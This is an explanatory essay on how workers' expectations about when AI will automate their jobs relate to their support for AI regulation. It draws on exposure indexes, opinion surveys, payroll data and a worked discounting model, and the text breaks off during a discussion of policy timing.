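# How workers' expected timing of automation shapes their support for AI regulation

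## Automation risk and the policies that answer it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people were paid to do. Since generative AI systems such as ChatGPT began to spread through offices in late 2022, social scientists have asked what people who fear for their jobs want from government. A worker who expects software to take over their job in three years seems to have more reason to want rules on AI than one who expects it in thirty. If so, public support for regulation should rise as people expect automation sooner.

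That claim depends on four smaller ones. Workers must have in mind a year by which they think a machine will do their job. A nearer date must make them worry more. The worry must lead them to prefer some policy, and specifically regulation rather than, say, a more generous unemployment benefit. That preference must then reach politics through a vote, a party or a union. Any of these links can be weak. In a simple linear model where this chain is the only route from expected date to vote, the overall correlation is the product of the correlations between successive steps. Three correlations of 0.3, each respectable on its own, would give an overall correlation of 0.027, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most surveys.

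Political scientists distinguish self-interested concern, about one's own job, from sociotropic concern, about jobs in the country as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), cites a survey which found that 62% of French people think AI puts jobs at risk. People can hold that view without worrying about their own jobs.

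### Exposure and perceived risk

Researchers often don't know when a worker expects their job to be automated. They do know the worker's occupation, which they can match to an exposure score, an estimate of how much of that occupation's work a technology could do. Perceived automation risk is the worker's own estimate of the chance of losing their job to automation within a stated period. The two measures can differ in either direction, since a translator with a very high exposure score may feel secure and a warehouse worker with a low one may be sure of losing their job to automation next year.

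Exposure scores and workers' sense of risk can influence each other. Some researchers build the scores by asking ordinary workers what AI could do, and the International Labour Organization's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) warns that such scores tend to follow people's sense of risk more than the technology's abilities. In turn, a worker who reads that her occupation is "highly exposed" may reasonably conclude that her job is in danger, as the economist Michelle Yin points out in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*. But most methods rate how automatable jobs are relative to one another and give no concrete timeline, a limitation that the research group Epoch AI stresses in *Challenges in predicting AI automation*. So a study showing that exposed workers want more regulation would, on its own, be weak evidence about workers who expect automation soon.

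Most exposure indexes start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes how the best-known indexes work. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2017) asked machine-learning experts to label a selection of whole occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier on those labels to score the rest. Edward Felten and co-authors (2018 onwards) combined expert ratings of AI's progress in areas such as image recognition with crowd workers' judgments of how each area relates to human abilities such as oral comprehension. They then weighted the abilities by their importance in each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) assessed, task by task, whether a large language model could halve the time needed without loss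 of quality. The most widely used version of their scores comes from task ratings made by GPT-4, itself a large language model.

These indexes disagree about who is at risk. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put them on a common list of American occupations and compared them with median wages:

| Index | Correlation with wages | Five highest-scoring occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, insurance underwriters, library technicians, tax preparers, telemarketers |
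| Felten and co-authors | +0.54 | Genetic counselors, financial examiners, actuaries, budget analysts, procurement clerks |
| Eloundou and colleagues | +0.42 | Survey researchers, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists, writers and authors, animal scientists |

Workers threatened by automation are typically badly paid according to Frey and Osborne's scores, but typically well paid according to the two later indexes. This is partly because Frey and Osborne's scores are older, and experts in the 2010s assumed that creative and social work would stay out of automation's reach. Two studies of the politics of "exposed workers" can therefore cover quite different people, with different incomes and probably different politics to begin with.

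The newer indexes mostly agree with each other, but exposure scores can vary widely depending on which language model produces them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model exposure score and Felten's index across 754 occupations. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same rubric and tasks, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold from one model to another. According to Northwestern University's account of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way.

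Estimates of exposure to AI differ partly because of how they count tasks that would need more than a general-purpose model, rather than because of disagreement about AI's abilities. Eloundou and colleagues score a task 1 if a general-purpose model is enough to halve the time it takes, ½ if the saving would need additional software or the ability to handle images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. If 40% of a job's work scores 1, 40% would need additional software and 20% scores 0, its exposure is 0.4 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.6. That figure would range from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on whether software that nobody has built yet gets no credit or full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rescored 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks and found that this weight explains most of the gap between their labels and the older ones. They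 add that no data can determine what the weight should be.

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that wide differences between forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable might explain why the public seems unsure what to think. That seems possible for people who follow the subject, but less likely for everyone else, who may not know about the forecasts.

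### Four families of policy

"More government action" can mean policies that have little in common. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) sorts politicians' proposals about AI and work into four categories, which can also be used to classify what workers want.

- Compensation replaces lost income. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, is the example that surveys on AI often use.
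- Retraining helps workers learn skills for other work, for instance through a publicly funded course for laid-off clerks.
- Restriction slows, taxes, conditions or forbids the use of labour-replacing technology. A robot tax, which makes it dearer for a firm to swap a worker for a machine, belongs here.
- Enablement speeds adoption up, as when a government subsidises small firms that buy AI tools.

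The policy families take effect at different times. Compensation arrives after someone has lost income, while restriction and enablement act on the technology before anyone knows who will lose. The families also can't be ranked by how much government intervention they involve, because a subsidy for adoption is state intervention just as a ban is. Enablement is by far the most common of the four in parliaments, by Chueri and Törnberg's count. Governments can pursue several at once, and some measures belong to more than one family. For example, a robot tax that pays for a basic income both restricts and compensates.

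Restriction is the type of policy closest to what people ordinarily mean by regulation. The claim that expecting automation sooner raises workers' support for regulation is, strictly, a claim about restriction. Evidence that worried workers want better unemployment insurance would support a different claim.

### Rules for workplaces and rules for frontier models

"AI regulation" can mean workplace rules, which bind employers, or frontier AI regulation, which binds the developers of the most capable models through requirements such as safety testing, licensing or limits on the pace of development. On workplace rules, Chueri and Törnberg mention the green and left-wing parliamentarians in Europe who have pressed for rights to information, explanation and human oversight when software makes decisions about staff. An employer's scheduling software could fall under workplace rules but not frontier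 ones. A translator might strongly want limits on how agencies use machine translation and have no view on whether a laboratory should test its next model before release.

Surveys often don't distinguish between rules for AI in the workplace and rules for AI developers. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and concluded in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most support robust measures to "regulate AI". That phrase could mean a rule for hiring software or a licence for a frontier laboratory, and someone worried about their job might have only the hiring rule in mind.

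Politicians also follow warnings about job losses with measures that reach well beyond jobs. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade. According to Chueri and Törnberg, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill a few months later for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. Such a moratorium would constrain developers of frontier models and everyone else who needs computing power. Workers may or may not make the same connection between job losses and broader AI regulation.

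### What a survey experiment can show

People who expect automation soon differ in many other ways from people who expect it late. They may be younger, read more technology news, or trust companies less, and any of these could explain why they favour regulation. A simple correlation between expected date and policy preference cannot tell these explanations apart.

A survey experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning respondents to groups that differ in what they read. One group might read a forecast that AI will replace most workers soon, another the same forecast with a distant date, and a control group nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the text if it is larger than chance would normally produce. Menon and Zhang (2025),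 in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, ran an experiment that varied the forecast date and got mostly null results.

A null result means that the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero. How informative that is depends on the size of the study. Suppose 600 people read about a near date for automation and 600 about a distant one, and support for limits on automation comes out at 52% and 50%. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly 4 points to a rise of nearly 8. That range excludes a dramatic effect but not a modest one. With 6,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.8 points, and an estimate near zero would be fairly strong evidence that the text made little difference.

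However, researchers control only the text that respondents read. Respondents who read that AI will take most jobs by next year may not believe it, so their policy views would have no reason to change and the study wouldn't show what a sincere belief would do. Careful researchers therefore ask respondents afterwards when they expect automation to happen. If the text changed that expectation but not the policy answers, the null result is evidence against the chain from expected timing to policy support. A real effect can still produce a null result for other reasons. An average can hide opposite reactions, if the same forecast makes some people want limits and others give up on politics. A paragraph that takes a minute to read is also a weak substitute for watching an employer stop replacing colleagues who leave.

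### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose about 6% from November 2022, and about 4% in the fifth of jobs with the highest exposure scores.

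Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

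Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller divergence. Their main exposure scores are the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Yin and colleagues found that scores of this kind depend on which model does the rating, but the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues report also holds with several other indexes.

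France looks broadly similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations fell too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. In Canada, however, a November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

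Together, the American and French findings suggest that workers with established jobs had seen little direct evidence of displacement by late 2026. People looking for their first job were the most likely to have felt a change, and a survey that samples only employed people will miss many of them.

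## How soon workers expect automation to reach their jobs

Surveys rarely ask workers what year they expect a machine to take over their job, and usually ask something easier. Some ask how likely this is within a fixed period. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked workers in four countries how likely AI was to automate their jobs within ten years. Other surveys have people choose from a list of dates that includes "never", and some ask only whether people are worried, without giving a date.

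The same group of people can look alarmed or relaxed depending on the type of question. In a divided office of ten workers, four might be certain that software will replace them within ten years and six certain that it won't. In an unsure office of ten, everyone might put the chance at 40%. Both offices would average 40% on a question about probability. If workers had to choose a date or "never" and chose whichever seemed most likely, four in the divided office would choose a date within ten years, and nobody in the unsure office would. If asked whether they were worried, all ten workers in the unsure office might say yes, or none might, depending on how they felt about a 40% chance.

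### Choosing a date

Some of the most detailed data on expected timing come from Sweden, although they concern the whole economy rather than the respondent's own job. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part in a survey, and 1,026 completed it between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to "a very large increase in unemployment", and those who did chose one of six periods for when it would happen. They answered a similar pair of questions about computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans.

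| Expected timing | Very large rise in unemployment | Machines able to do all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 6–10 years | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| 11–20 years | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| More than 20 years | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Never | 59.1% | 71.6% |

The median answer was that AI would never cause mass unemployment. About 41% of respondents expected it to, including 28% who expected this within ten years and 9% who expected it within five.

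Swedes disagreed more about whether mass unemployment would come than about when. Of those who expected it, about two-thirds (27.8 out of 40.9) expected it within ten years. This makes it hard to correlate expected dates with policy views. Leaving out the people who answered "never" discards most of the sample, while treating "never" as a very late date confuses the belief that mass unemployment won't happen with the belief that it will happen late.

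Three-quarters of the people invited did not complete the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The survey also made people who were unsure answer yes or no. Someone who put the chance of mass unemployment at 40% would presumably have answered that it won't happen, and be listed in the table under "never". Older people tended to give earlier dates for mass unemployment, but the correlation was weak (−0.13), and neither education nor gender made a noticeable difference.

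### Giving a probability

Americans seemed to expect capable machines much sooner when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 of them in 2018. The researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of such machines at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, part of the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey report.

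In Sweden six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, only 13% expected machines to be able to do all types of jobs within ten years. Definitions may explain part of this gap, since doing almost all tasks is easier than doing all types of jobs. The two publics may also differ, but the type of question probably matters a good deal. People who have no idea often say "fifty-fifty" when asked for a percentage, and the median of 54% may partly reflect that.

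Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether the time frame in a question affected people's answers, as GovAI's *Trend across time* describes. They asked respondents whether they agreed that automation and AI "will create more jobs than they will eliminate", and randomly assigned each person a version about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or one with no period. More people disagreed than agreed, and about a quarter of each group answered "don't know". Agreement seemed to rise slightly with longer periods, but the differences were not statistically significant.

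This result puzzled Zhang and Dafoe, because someone who expects machines to take over more and more tasks should be gloomier about the next 50 years than about the next 10. They suggest that people may expect a decade of disruption before institutions adapt and the labour market settles. This explanation is consistent with the 54% figure. It is also logically possible, because net job creation can fall and then recover, unlike the chance that something has happened by a given date, which can only rise as the date gets later.

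Another explanation is that people barely noticed the time period in the question. Each respondent saw at most one period, so nothing drew attention to it. But in the question on machine intelligence, the same people gave figures for all three dates, and the median rose from each date to the next. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. If people did barely notice the period, then many answer questions about automation and jobs from a general feeling, and changing the number of years in the question will have little effect on their answers.

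### Worrying without a date

Gallup has asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Accounts such as The Hill's *More Americans worry technology could make their jobs obsolete* describe this as a worry about the "near future", but respondents decide for themselves how near that is, so a worker who is sure they will be replaced in 2040 could truthfully say they aren't worried.

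The share of U.S. workers who worried about losing their jobs to technology stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021, then reached 22% in 2023, according to Editor & Publisher. It was 20% in 2025. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that it rose seven points to 27% in interviews conducted in August 2026, the highest in the series.

The seven-point rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults, not all of whom will have had jobs. If each year's sample included 600 workers, the margin of error on the rise would be about five points, so the true rise could have been between 2 and 12 points. More workers worried about a cut in their benefits (33%) than about technology, while 24% worried about a layoff.

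Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026) reports that 34% of US workers aged 18 to 44 worried about losing their jobs to technology, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. Worry in the younger group had risen eight points since 2025. The age gap is a reason not to treat worry as a measure of how soon workers expect automation, since older people in Sweden gave slightly earlier dates.

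The pattern by education has reversed since 2021, when 8% of graduates were worried, compared with about 24% of workers without a degree. Graduates had almost caught up by 2023, at 20%, and by 2026 they were more worried than non-graduates, at 29% against 25%. Nearly all of the increase since 2021 has been among graduates. The occupations ranked as most exposed changed in a similar way, from badly paid ones in older indexes to well-paid ones in newer indexes. But *Replaced by a Machine?*, from America's New Majority Project, found that high earners were less worried in 2023, at 17% of workers with household incomes above $100,000 against 27% of those below.

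A differently worded question can double the total. *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era* (Prenori, 2026) reports a survey by ETS, an educational testing organisation, in which 58% of US workers feared becoming obsolete in the future workforce. "The future workforce" could mean any year, and people can fear that their skills will go out of date without expecting a machine to take their job. In the same survey, 75% of US workers had no clear idea what the jobs of 2035 would involve, so most of them probably had no firm date in mind for the end of their own job.

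### One's own job and other people's

In Latin American data, answers may depend a lot on whose job the question is about. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analysed responses from 48,403 people in 16 countries to Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey. The survey's question on automation changed over the years. The ranges below cover the four groups into which the researchers sorted respondents, from "optimistic institutionalists" to "disillusioned pessimists".

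| Year | Statement | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will eliminate more jobs than they create | 74–79% |
| 2018 | Robots will take my job or a family member's job | 83–85% |
| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within 10 years | 42–48% |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job within 10 years | 45–49% |

Cremaschi and colleagues treat the four versions of the question as conceptually equivalent so that they can model them together, but acknowledge that the wording probably affected the results. The versions are clearly not equivalent for measuring when people expect automation to happen. Agreement fell by more than a third between 2018 and 2020, but the survey also dropped relatives from the question and added a ten-year limit, so the effect of each change is unknown. The 2018 figure also looks suspicious because no respondent chose "strongly disagree", compared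 with over 12% in each of the later waves. It is safer to compare 2017, when about three-quarters of people expected a net loss of jobs in general, with 2023, when just under half expected to lose their own within ten years.

Recent American polls also show a gap between what people expect for jobs in general and how much they worry about their own. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, according to *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026). Two months later, 34% of workers under 45 told Gallup that they worried about their own job. The comparison is rough because the polls cover different age groups and periods, and expecting something isn't the same as worrying about it.

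People who expect job losses for others but not for themselves may be reasonable. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly expect fewer jobs while nine workers in ten correctly expected to keep theirs. Asking workers for probabilities allows a stricter test. Suppose a representative sample of workers put their own risk at 20% on average, and the average worker's risk at 40%. Both estimates can't be right, because the average worker's risk is the average of all workers' individual risks. To run this test, researchers would have to ask the same people about both risks, using the same wording and time period.

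### What feeds expectations

News about AI seems to matter even to people who have seen little displacement. The 2023 rise in Gallup's series came within a year of ChatGPT's release, when few workers could have seen software replace a colleague. Gallup's Lydia Saad told Marketplace (2023) that the rise "almost exclusively happened among college graduates", the people whose writing and analysis ChatGPT most visibly imitated. Mahoning Matters noted that worries about layoffs and reduced hours stayed more or less steady that year, so general fear about the economy probably doesn't explain the rise.

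Workers' fear of obsolescence rose in 2026 even though general concern about AI had hardly changed since 2023, which suggests that something more specific to work was behind the rise. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives Pew's figures for Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Their share jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, in step with Gallup's series, and was 52% again in 2026.

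Employers' behaviour may be one cause of workers' worry. Two-thirds of employers say that AI has changed what they look for in entry-level workers (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026, *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most*). Young applicants would notice such a change first, and their employment in exposed occupations has fallen. This fits the age pattern in Gallup's data, but it doesn't show that employers' behaviour caused the worry. Workers can also become more worried without expecting automation by a particular year.

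Using AI at work could push expectations either way. In Jacobs's survey, people who used it saw it as more of a threat to their own job and less of a threat to society, especially in India. This is a correlation, and workers in exposed occupations are probably more likely to use AI. Experience with AI also makes its failures obvious. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) sorted the concerns that US workers described in their own words about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Among workers with concerns, 45% mentioned distrust of AI's accuracy or reliability, and only 23% mentioned losing their job. A worker who corrects a system's mistakes every day may well think it is many years from replacing them, at least until a better version arrives.

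Expert forecasts seem to have had less influence, at least in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe combined their respondents' probabilities using the same method as an earlier survey of AI researchers. The public's combined forecast implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, while the researchers' forecast implied the same chance by 2061. The researchers' survey used a stricter definition, but Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains such a large difference, partly because a pilot survey with another definition also produced early dates.

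### Have expected dates moved closer?

The evidence that workers now expect automation sooner is indirect. Pew comes fairly close to measuring this expectation with a question about the next 20 years. The share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs over those 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

However, a rise like this can happen because more people expect job losses at all, even if nobody changes their mind about the timing. The share of people who expect losses within 20 years is the share who expect them at all, multiplied by the proportion of that group who expect them within 20 years. If, for example, these were 76% and 80% in 2024, the result would be 61%. It would rise to 73% if the first figure rose to 91% and the second stayed the same, or if the first stayed the same and the second rose to 96%. Pew would have to ask about a second period, or ask for a date, to tell these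 two cases apart.

The Latin American surveys have the advantage that, in both 2020 and 2023, they asked about people's own jobs over nearly identical ten-year periods. Overall agreement changed little, but strong agreement rose by four percentage points in each of the four groups, from 11–13% to 15–17%, so some people became more certain. The data stop in 2023, before much of AI's progress.

In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) announced a two-year project that may provide better evidence by tracking Americans' beliefs about AI in the workplace. It builds on a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians, whom Magistro's team divided into people who expect AI to complement workers, people who expect it to replace them, sceptics and the uncertain. However, these categories cover how AI will affect work, so people can move between them without changing when they expect automation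 to happen.

Experts now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2016, when AI researchers' forecasts implied a date of 2061. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Fors Connolly and colleagues cite, high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 14 years earlier than the 2016 forecasts implied. In April 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2031.

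But experts' answers depend heavily on wording, as the public's do. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the corresponding date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap of more than 69 years as an example of how framing affects experts. It is hard to see why machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would need another seven decades to do every job. If specialists are this inconsistent, an ordinary worker's estimate deserves a wide margin of error.

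The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the most recent comparison of experts and the public. From October 2025 to February 2026, it surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists who work on AI in companies or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would produce anyway.

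Experts also expected that if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, labour force participation would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. Someone can therefore expect highly capable AI very soon and still expect most jobs to last for decades.

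These forecasts are far milder than the answers in Latin America, where almost half of respondents expected robots to take their own job within ten years. Part of the difference arises because the experts forecast labour force participation, which does not fall when people who lose their jobs to automation find other work. For example, a translator who loses her job to software and becomes a teacher is still in the labour force.

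## Why the expected date should matter to a worker

A translator who loses her job to software and becomes a teacher may earn less. Her loss depends on the size of the pay cut, when it begins and how long she would have kept working. An early date is worse because the pay cut lasts for more years, and because most people care more about losing money soon than much later.

### The cost of losing a job to automation

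The model below is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose automation costs a worker L dollars a year from year a until she retires in year T. She discounts the future at rate r, which means that a dollar t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars to her today. Adding up her discounted losses gives their present value, the sum that would be equally bad to lose today:

present value = (L/r) × (e^(−ra) − e^(−rT))

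If a is later than T, she has retired before the machine arrives and loses nothing.

Let L be $20,000 and r be 5%, so L/r is $400,000. If automation arrives in three years, a worker 30 years from retirement loses $400,000 × (0.861 − 0.223), or about $255,000. A worker five years from retirement loses $400,000 × (0.861 − 0.779), or about $33,000.

| Automation arrives in | Loss, 30 years from retirement | Loss, 5 years from retirement |
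|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $255,000 | $33,000 |
| 5 years | $222,000 | $0 |
| 20 years | $58,000 | $0 |
| 22 years | $44,000 | $0 |

The younger worker has an expected loss at every date in the table, and it is over four times as large if automation comes in 3 years as in 20. The older worker has an expected loss only if automation comes within five years. If both changed their forecast from 20 years to 10, the younger worker's expected loss would rise by about $95,000 and the older worker's would stay at zero.

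A policy that delayed automation from year 3 to year 5 would save the younger and older workers about $33,000 each, because it protects the same two years of pay for both. That is 13% of the younger worker's loss and all of the older worker's. Delaying automation from year 20 to year 22 would save the younger worker only about $14,000. So a self-interested worker should be willing to pay more for a delay when she expects automation soon, as long as she won't have retired by then.

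### Delay, retraining or compensation

Suppose a retraining course costs $20,000 in fees and lost time, and lets a worker recover half of the pay she would otherwise lose from year 3. The course is worth about $128,000 to the younger worker and about $16,000 to the older one, so only the younger worker should take it.

The value of compensation depends on how long it lasts. An unemployment benefit of $10,000 a year for two years, starting in year 3, would be worth about $16,000 to either worker. This would cover half of the older worker's loss but only 6% of the younger worker's. If the benefit lasted until retirement, it would cover half of each worker's loss.

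Workers close to retirement should therefore favour delay or a temporary benefit, either of which can give them an income until their pension starts. Younger workers should want delay too, but they have more to gain from retraining or from compensation that lasts for decades. Workers who expect to retire before automation arrives gain nothing from any of these policies, and might oppose them if the policies raise their taxes. A union has members in all of these positions, and may itself plan only as far as the end of the current contract.

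### A yearly risk instead of a date

Most workers probably don't have a firm date in mind. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 35% chance of losing her job to automation within ten years, and that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly rate is h, her chance of still having the job after t years is e^(−ht). Her chance of still having it after ten years is 65%, so e^(−10h) = 0.65 and h = −ln(0.65)/10, or about 4.3% a year. Simply dividing 35% by ten gives 3.5%, which is too low because it implies only a 30% chance of losing the job over ten years.

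The worker's expected loss in year t is now L × (1 − e^(−ht)), and discounting this over the rest of her career gives:

expected present value = L × [(1 − e^(−rT))/r − (1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r+h)]

With the same L and r as before, this comes to about $109,000 for the worker 30 years from retirement, who has a 73% chance of losing her job before she retires, and about $8,500 for the worker five years from retirement, whose chance is 19%.

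At this rate of risk, automation has an even chance of arriving within 16 years. If a survey asked the older worker for a single date, she might reasonably say "in 16 years", and a researcher would conclude that she had nothing at stake. Two workers who give the same date can have quite different reasons to care about it, depending on how sure they are.

Replacing the date with a yearly risk also changes who gains from regulation. A rule that halved that risk would save the younger worker about $45,000 and the older one about $4,000, whereas the two-year delay saved both the same amount. The prediction that older workers should be especially keen on delay holds only if they are fairly sure that automation will come just before they retire.

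### What the model leaves out

Some workers will earn more because of AI before it replaces them, if it ever does, and these gains make the date matter more. Suppose a worker 30 years from retirement gets an extra $3,000 a year until AI takes her job. If that happens in 20 years, the extra pay is worth about $38,000 today, which offsets most of her $58,000 loss. If it happens in three years, the extra pay is worth about $8,000, against a loss of $255,000. Workers do seem to respond to possible financial gains. In an experiment reported in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' view of automation, while the prospect of more say over how employers use it had no significant effect. Amazon sponsored the survey, but the researchers designed it independently.

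Automation can also make goods cheaper, which gives everyone a reason to oppose limits on it, including people who have already retired.

Families can matter more than either of these. Suppose the worker five years from retirement has a daughter with 30 years to go in the same occupation, and cares half as much about her daughter's losses as about her own. Her stake in her daughter's job is then nearly four times her stake in her own, so she would behave as if her planning horizon were much longer than her career.

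In the model, a job and a cheque of the same value are also interchangeable. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, point out that people who stand to lose from economic change may prefer protection to compensation, even if protection costs society more, because it lets them keep their job, identity and social surroundings. A 60-year-old facing a small financial loss might still fight hard to finish her career in the job she has always done.

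Finally, the policy may not work. If the older worker thinks a limit on automation has only a one-in-four chance of delaying it by two years, the limit is worth about $8,000 to her instead of $33,000. She would still pay any taxes or higher prices that came with the limit.

### How people picture the future

Construal level theory, from psychology, offers another reason to expect the date to matter. It holds that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Similarly, a worker who expects to lose her job in 20 years might think about "technological change", while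 one who expects to lose it in two years might think about her mortgage.

The evidence for this theory is now in serious doubt. In a well-known 1998 experiment, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked people to imagine doing activities either tomorrow or next year. According to *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats*, those who imagined moving into a new flat next year were more likely to see it as "starting a new life" than as packing boxes. The difference between the groups was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people as part of a 78-laboratory project, the difference was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16.

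*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in defence of the theory, attributes the result to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations of distance. It also presents a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of time. Even if this defence is right, the effect concerns the difference between tomorrow and next year, and it may not extend to the difference between 3 and 20 years. It is also unclear whether abstract thinking reduces support for regulation. According to the theory, people who think abstractly focus on an action's purpose rather than how to carry it out, which could make a distant rule to protect jobs more attractive.

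Present bias has better support, but probably has less to do with the expected date than it seems to. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In the standard model, she multiplies the value of everything in the future by a number β below 1, on top of ordinary discounting. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies and estimates β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards.

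However, β reduces all future losses by the same proportion. If β is 0.94, the younger worker's loss falls from $255,000 to about $239,000 when automation is three years away, and from $58,000 to about $54,000 when it is 20 years away. The loss from the earlier date is still over four times as large. But both losses now weigh less against sacrifices she has to make today, such as giving up her evenings for a retraining course. Present bias therefore gives workers a reason to put off preparing for automation, whether they expect it in 3 years or in 20.

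Other models of impatience, such as hyperbolic discounting, treat near and distant dates differently. With ordinary discounting at 5%, each extra year of delay reduces the weight a person gives a loss by about 5%, however far away the loss already is. With hyperbolic discounting, an extra year makes less difference the further away the loss is. For example, if a loss t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t), moving it from year 3 to year 4 reduces its weight by 7%, but moving it from year 20 to year 21 reduces it by only 3%. Someone who discounts like this would react more strongly when a near date moves than when a distant one does.

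### Why people discount long-term policies

In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews study whether voters care when a policy pays off. They ran a survey experiment with 1,067 Americans about Social Security, the public pension system. Respondents read that the system would run short of money, leading to large tax rises and benefit cuts, and that a reform could prevent this through smaller, immediate tax rises and cuts. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether the shortage would come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

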